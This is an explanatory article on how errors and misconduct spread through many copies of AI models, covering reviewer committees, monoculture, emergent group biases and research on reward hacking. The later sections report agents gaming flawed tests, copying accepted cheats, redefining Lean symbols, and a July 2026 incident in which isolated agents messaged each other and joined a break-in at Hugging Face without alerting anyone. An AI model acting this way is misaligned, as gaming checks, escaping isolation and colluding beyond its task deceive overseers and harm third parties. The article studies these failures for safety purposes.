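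Shared errors on good work have the opposite effect. If all reviewers wrongly reject the same good changes, those changes fail under any of these rules, so a stricter rule adds fewer wrong rejections than it would if the errors were independent. In this example, with independent errors, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three once a wrong approval does more than 16 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If one good change in ten looks bad to every reviewer, and errors on bad changes are independent, that figure drops to about 6. A designer therefore needs to measure how correlated reviewers' errors are separately for good and bad work.

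Unanimous approval can again be a warning. With the shared blind spot, 7% of changes that get all five approvals are bad, compared with 0.04% of those that get exactly four. Approving changes with three or four approvals and rejecting the unanimous ones would cost only 350. In practice, sending the unanimous ones to a different kind of check would make more sense. Li and Hai show that unanimity can be weaker evidence than near-unanimity when errors are more correlated on bad work than on good.

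Li and Hai tested their method on 174,384 votes by 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai chose thresholds using half the items and measured the cost on the other half. For values of κ from 0.25 to 4, majority voting had an average cost of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing thresholds by cost while assuming independence lowered this to 52.50, and allowing for correlation lowered it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking costs into account, although allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

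Extra copies of a model added almost nothing as reviewers in Li and Hai's tests. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between reviewers' underlying tendencies to approve, which is usually higher than the correlation between their yes-or-no votes. The median estimate was 1.00 for repeated votes by one model, compared with about 0.6 for open models from different families. But the models had to answer in one word without reasoning first, which gave them few chances to make random mistakes that another copy could correct.

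### What agreement looks like to a user

People often ask several AI advisers the same question and see only their answers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often such a panel looks divided, meaning that each side has at least two votes. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, this probability is

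1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel looks divided 61% of the time. If advisers are right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to look divided than to have a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, a panel of 14 is large enough.

Users may therefore lose trust in a panel that is working well. Some loss of trust is reasonable when the vote is close, because the majority of those 14 advisers is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

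Too little disagreement among advisers can be a more serious warning sign than too much. If advisers disagree less often than they would if their errors were independent, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability, they probably share errors. Sasahara and colleagues have not yet tested how people respond to agreement or disagreement among advisers.

Agreement is still useful for deciding which questions people should review. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three different models read news sources and decided how 1,189 bets on real events had turned out. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time. On the 47% of questions where the models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people, which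 would leave about 12 wrong answers unreviewed.

### What a second copy catches

Copies are more useful as reviewers when the work is long and its flaws are easy to overlook. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh copies of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. Both copies found only about half of the errors that at least one of them found, so a second copy did catch errors that the first had missed.

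One review by a copy and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. This was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones. The experiment was small, and Song could not verify all the records of the Claude reviews.

A reviewer who can change the work can also damage it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution and wrote a final version without running any code. These are the shares of final programs that passed hidden tests:

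| Writer | No review | Reviewed by a copy | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs, reviews by a copy fixed 21 and broke 6, so the model could recognise many of its own errors. When Claude wrote them, reviews by a copy fixed 3 and broke 3, while reviews by GPT-5.5 fixed 3 and broke 13. A different model can therefore be a worse reviewer than a copy if it is weaker at the task. Claude working alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost.

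### Copies compared with other reviewers

A copy becomes a more independent reviewer if it can run the program, open the source behind a claim, or look for one type of flaw that the author had no instruction to consider. A false belief about a piece of software may not survive a look at the manual, but a copy that feels sure of the belief may never open it. Gradient Institute recommends adding human review, rule-based checks and judges with different training. Each kind of reviewer suits different errors:

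| Reviewer | Can catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with the same material | Random slips, such as a forgotten case | Errors caused by beliefs or habits in the shared weights |
| Copy with new evidence or tools | Errors that a source or a test run exposes | Errors it sees no reason to investigate |
| Different model | Some of the author's blind spots | Errors common to many models |
| Mechanical test or proof checker | Every failure of the exact condition it checks | Anything outside that condition, including a wrong specification |
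| Human reviewer | Results that are not what people wanted, or that ignore facts the model never received | Flaws in large volumes of work or outside the person's expertise |

Even a mediocre reviewer can catch more of the remaining flaws than many extra copies can, if its errors are different. In the opening example, 8% of flaws got past any number of copies. Adding a reviewer that catches only 60% of flaws, but is as likely to catch the copies' blind spots as any other flaw, would reduce this to 3.2%. If the reviewer shared half of those blind spots and caught 60% of the rest, 5.6% of flaws would get through, which is still below 8%.

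A person who saves time by reviewing only split votes will miss bad changes that every copy approves. In the committee example with a shared blind spot, the rule of three approvals let through about 22 bad changes, and 20 of them had unanimous approval. Checking a random sample of the unanimous approvals would reveal that the blind spot exists and roughly how common it is.

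## How errors and misconduct spread through many copies

Copies of the same model share its flaws, so they can all fail in the same circumstances even if they never communicate. A blind spot that lets a few bad changes past one committee does far more damage when copies work in thousands of places. Misbehaviour can also start with one copy and spread to others that read its messages or build on its work. Keeping copies apart prevents this spread but doesn't fix the flaws they already share.

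### One flaw in every copy

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field has the same crop variety.

Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five companies, and each company's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. The software is 90% accurate whether or not the companies share it, but the errors fall on different people:

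| | Five systems with independent errors | One system at all five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | 4,095 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by all five | 0.1 on average | 1,000 |

The shared system does more harm here because one acceptance is enough to get a job, so only people rejected by every company are shut out. In a conjunctive task, where all five decisions must be right, sharing would be an advantage. All five would be right for 90% of people with the shared system, but for only 59% with independent systems.

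Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this kind of overlap as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

H is 1 if errors are independent. With the shared system in the example, it is 0.1/0.1^5, or 10,000. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Systems built on the same general-purpose model gave mixed results. Failures overlapped more when developers trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the model's weights. Unmodified copies of one model have even more in common than these systems, since they share all their weights.

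Even unrelated systems tend to fail on the same hard cases, so a value of H above 1 does not prove that sharing is the cause. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly finds that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline. A fair test of copies would compare their H with that of different models on the same cases.

Sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person, picking in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that is identical for both. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that picks second gets the second name on the list. If that firm uses its own ranking instead, it often still gets its first choice. When two equally accurate rankings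 disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is typically better than its second, so the second firm benefits from an independent ranking.

Under two such conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgement and that each firm does best to use, even though both end up worse off than if neither had used it. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because a perfect ranking identifies the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave.

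Failures that happen at the same time can do more harm than the same number spread over time. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), misleading information made AI traders err together, and tracking error rose to five to seven times its level with random noise alone. Using models from several companies did not reliably prevent this, because two capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company.

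One safety advantage of shared weights is that a developer who corrects a flaw can update every copy with the new weights.

### Groups that settle on what their members did not prefer

When copies interact, a group can develop preferences that its members did not have at the start. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that copies interacting in pairs can agree on a shared word with nobody directing them. Groups could favour one word even when a single copy had no preference.

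Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how this depends on the size of the group. In each encounter, two randomly chosen copies each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy then learns what the other chose, and its prompt lists its last five encounters. They tested eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. All members of a group ran on the same model.

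Interaction among copies sometimes amplified a preference that single copies already had, and sometimes created one where there had been none. GPT-4o copies began neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand almost always. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama copy preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

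A group of copies can reverse its members' initial preference because each copy's later choices depend on what it has seen. Suppose each copy of a hypothetical model first picks word A 60% of the time and repeats its word after matching another copy. After a mismatch, a copy that said A switches half the time and a copy that said B switches a fifth of the time. Two such copies settle on B 54% of the time. In a very large group, luck matters little and each mismatch moves the group towards B on average, so B nearly always wins, even though a vote on the first answers would have chosen A.

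The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never agreed. Models with almost the same initial preferences could also settle on different words. Given "her" and "his", groups of QwQ and Phi chose "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama chose "his".

The results show that a preference measured in one copy can be a poor predictor of what a thousand interacting copies will do. They don't show how often groups make errors on useful work, because neither word in a pair was correct and Flint and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to reveal bias.

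### Cheating that passes from copy to copy

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether rule-breaking spreads in the same way. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, roughly 16,000 of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test. An honest agent could submit a correct program or report the fault.

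Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents in a live team might differ in other ways, so Vaid also planted records and changed only the number of accepted cheats. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised cheating from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

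The 44% baseline is probably so much higher than 7% because of one sentence, in which Vaid told agents that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. Agents seem to have taken this as permission to cheat. When they worked alone and were told this, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

A cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which may explain why rejecting it only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

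To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because cheating was easier on some problems, which would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. The planted records are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

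Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh copy took over with only written notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

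Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent working on Lean proofs that found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made the statement trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques and found the fraudulent ones. Vaid notes that some agents reported the cheating but had no way to stop it.

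### Whether mixed groups resist better

None of these experiments compares a group of copies with a group of different models, so they don't show that identical weights make cheating spread faster. Flint and colleagues studied only groups of copies. Vaid tested several models but reports no result for teams that combined them.

Models can copy a cheat without having identical weights. Vaid found that seeing an accepted cheat raised cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other work that Vaid cites found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than GPT-5.5, so resistance in one experiment may not carry over to another.

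If some models resist copying cheats, mixing models could slow the spread. Suppose each cheater's program reaches six other agents, and 40% of those on a susceptible model copy it. One cheater then leads to 2.4 more, and cheating grows. If 60% of the agents run on a model that never copies, one cheater leads to only 0.96 more, and cheating eventually dies out. Using the resistant model for every agent would be better still, but a mixture reduces the risk when the designer doesn't know which model will resist. Mixing would help less if all agents read one shared record, because a single accepted cheat would reach every susceptible agent at once.

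### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills. They were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 took part, and about 700 of these joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which examined around 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

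Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several: 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wrote about helping other agents. The main motive seemed to be learning about the scoring for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

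Both routes to mass failure probably contributed. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model, so the same kind of impossible task could lead many of them to look for a way to cheat. The messages then let them share discoveries and divide the work. METR believes the group reached some goals that even a long-running single agent of similar ability could not have. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

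Agents often recognised that the break-in was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack, over 90% joined. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

These figures don't measure how strongly the agents influenced one another. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. So the 1,200 were not a typical sample of the tens of thousands. Estimating the influence would require giving similar agents the same tasks and letting only some of them read the messages. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and expects that some of the errors in that analysis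 went unnoticed.

### Testing one copy and testing a population

Testing a single instance reveals more about a group of copies than testing one person reveals about a crowd, because all copies have the same weights. Repeated runs of one prompt therefore show how often any copy will respond to it in a given way. Such tests can find a shared flaw if they include the situation that triggers it.

Tests of a single copy can even predict how a group will behave, if they cover everything its members might see. Flint and colleagues measured each model's probability of choosing each word after all 1,365 possible histories of up to five encounters. Simulated groups based on these probabilities closely matched experiments with real copies. In ordinary work, there are far too many possible histories to list. A developer who tests a model only with an empty record would find Luna's 7% but not the 94%.

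Rare behaviour is also more likely to appear in a larger population. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of cheating without an example to follow. A test of 100 separate runs has a 90% chance of finding no cheating. Among 1,200 copies, however, there is a 70% chance that at least one will cheat, and if the others can see its work, they may follow its example.

A group test can start with one misbehaving copy and measure how many others follow. Repeating it with different numbers of copies would reveal thresholds like those in the word game. Testers can also change what the copies read, whether an automatic check approves bad work, and whether an honest copy can warn the others or reverse an approval. They should measure how often all copies fail together as well as how often the average copy fails. To compare groups of copies with groups of different models, they would need models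 that misbehave equally often when alone. Both kinds of group would also need the same network and the same first cheat.

Because models from different companies share many errors, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends judging a mixed group's diversity by how its models behave rather than by the number of providers. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes a measure for deliberate attacks, based on how much vulnerabilities differ between the models in a pool.

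Group tests are expensive because agents that influence one another do not provide independent evidence, so the whole group must be run many times. Vaid's 12 networks contained over 3,000 positions but were only 12 separate trials of how a large network behaves. If one network in twenty collapsed into cheating, there would be a 54% chance that none of 12 trials showed it. Developers publish few such tests. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the reports developers release about their models: some basic tests of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5, and a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.
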